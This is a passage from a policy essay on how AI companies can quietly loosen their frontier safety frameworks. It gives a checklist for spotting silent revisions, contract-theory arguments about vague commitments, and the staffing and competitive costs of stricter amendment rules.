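| Outside testing | Finds a flaw, which the company fixes | Does not happen |
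| Release | Month 18 | Month 16 |

The company has not stated anything false, since model E really is below the new threshold. It might also satisfy California's law.

Real announcements can be just as uninformative. Google DeepMind's definition of one threshold once included the example of AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024 rate. According to Zhu, the company later replaced the number and dates with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu does not infer an intent to deceive from such changes.

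### A checklist for existing frameworks

Researchers already score safety frameworks, usually on their contents at one point in time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening. This checklist focuses on whether a reader could detect a quiet revision and whether the company could benefit from one.

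| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Can you read every earlier version? | Old links lead to the newest text, or the text changes under the same version number |
| Does each threshold have a test and a pass mark? | The threshold depends on words like "significant", with no number or example |
| Does the threshold have a fixed point of comparison? | It refers to "historical rates" or "existing tools", with no date |
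| Is there a warning level? | The public first hears of a danger on launch day |
| Is there a rule for uncertain results? | Staff decide case by case |
| Does a breach stop any work? | The company only has to write a report |
| Who can restart the work? | The official responsible for the launch |
| Does the framework cover in-house models? | Its duties begin at release |
| How soon can a loosening take effect? | On the day the company publishes it, or earlier |
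| Which version governs a model already under assessment? | The framework does not specify |
| Does the company list each change and its direction? | It writes that it has "clarified" or "streamlined" its approach |
| Does it publish results under the original version? | It publishes only "below the threshold" |
| Can outside evaluators publish freely? | The company can block a review or withdraw silently |

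The first question matters most, because nobody can check a revision without the old text. Zhu found nine cases in which companies had replaced a file without changing its address or version label, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Anthropic's changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

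OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework only partly passes on the question about uncertain results. In it, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. For example, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability without definitive evidence. But the framework gives this as an example of past caution and does not promise to repeat it, and the final decision reflects "a holistic judgment".

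### The risk of vaguer promises

If outsiders can hold a company to its precise promises, the company has a reason to make vague ones. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Bernheim and Whinston (1998) study a similar problem in contracts. They argue that when nobody can verify some aspects of performance, it is often best to leave other, verifiable aspects unspecified.

One reason, according to Rasmusen, is that specifying only part of the work can make people concentrate too much on that part. In a safety framework, outsiders can check a test score more easily than how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. A company that promised only to act on the score might put less effort into the test. Rasmusen also notes that people may avoid proposing a term because doing so could reveal private information. If an AI company suddenly proposed a detailed threshold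 for biological weapons, others might suspect that its next model was close to reaching it.

These arguments are weaker for safety frameworks than for contracts. Leaving something out of a contract can protect the more vulnerable party, who can use the omission as a threat if the other side behaves badly. The people a dangerous model might harm did not negotiate the framework and cannot make such a threat, so vague wording mostly protects the company.

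A number in OpenAI's safety framework would have left less to argue about in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework ambiguous and read the disputed safeguards as depending on long-range autonomy, an ability it had no definitive way to measure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous.

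The amendment rule helps with companies that already have precise thresholds, because removing a number counts as loosening the commitment. An outside check of the testers' methods partly answers Bernheim and Whinston's concern, since it makes effort easier to verify. Legislators could also reduce penalties for a company that misses a precise target and promptly reports the miss, so that vague wording is no longer the safer choice.

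The hardest drawback to reduce is that, even with these measures, a company can make its first framework vague, or publish none where the law allows that. Only outside pressure can prevent this, such as a legal minimum like the measurable tiers in the EU's Code of Practice.

### Delay, staff time and rivals

A slow amendment process can keep a bad threshold in force. If the two faulty tasks had pushed model C over the breach level, the company would have had to suspend a model that was probably harmless. An exception for that one model might take weeks, rather than the four months needed to change the threshold for every model.

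A company that revises its framework often would also have several changes waiting at once. Anthropic published four revisions in just over three months, starting in April 2026. Under these rules, if each had included a loosening, the first would still have been pending when the company proposed the fourth. A company could avoid this by proposing its loosenings together twice a year, although some corrections would then take longer.

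Bernheim and Whinston's argument also suggests leaving some things open. The clauses fix the threshold and the procedure for changing it, but the company can improve its prompts, filters and security without notice. These improvements let it avoid most of the harm from a bad threshold, if evaluators are available at short notice.

Staff time is a smaller problem. Suppose each of the six test rounds adds three days of reporting, each of the two proposals takes 15 days, the breach takes 40 and the yearly account takes 10. The total is 98 working days over 18 months, or less than a third of one person's time. Listing the changes is manageable even for a very large revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which would take about 43 hours to list at half an hour each.

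A language model can draft such a list, as one did for Zhu's study, with a person checking every entry. Staffing is a harder problem, because the people who understand the tests best will be needed for the paperwork just when a model is close to a threshold. Preparing the forms and hiring the evaluators in advance would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

The invented company also lost two months to its rivals because one clause suspends work after a breach. Most of the clauses, which require it to keep old versions, list changes and publish results under both thresholds, do not delay a launch. GovAI suggests other fairly undemanding commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a set level of capability.

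Shared rules would spread that cost among developers. In August 2026, OpenAI called for strengthening California's AI safety law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Legislators could limit that effect by applying the costly duties only to the largest developers, but companies outside their jurisdiction might still gain ground.

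Until such rules exist, a company that will suspend work only if others do too should say so in the first version of its commitment. The promise would be weaker, but nobody would mistake it for an unconditional one.
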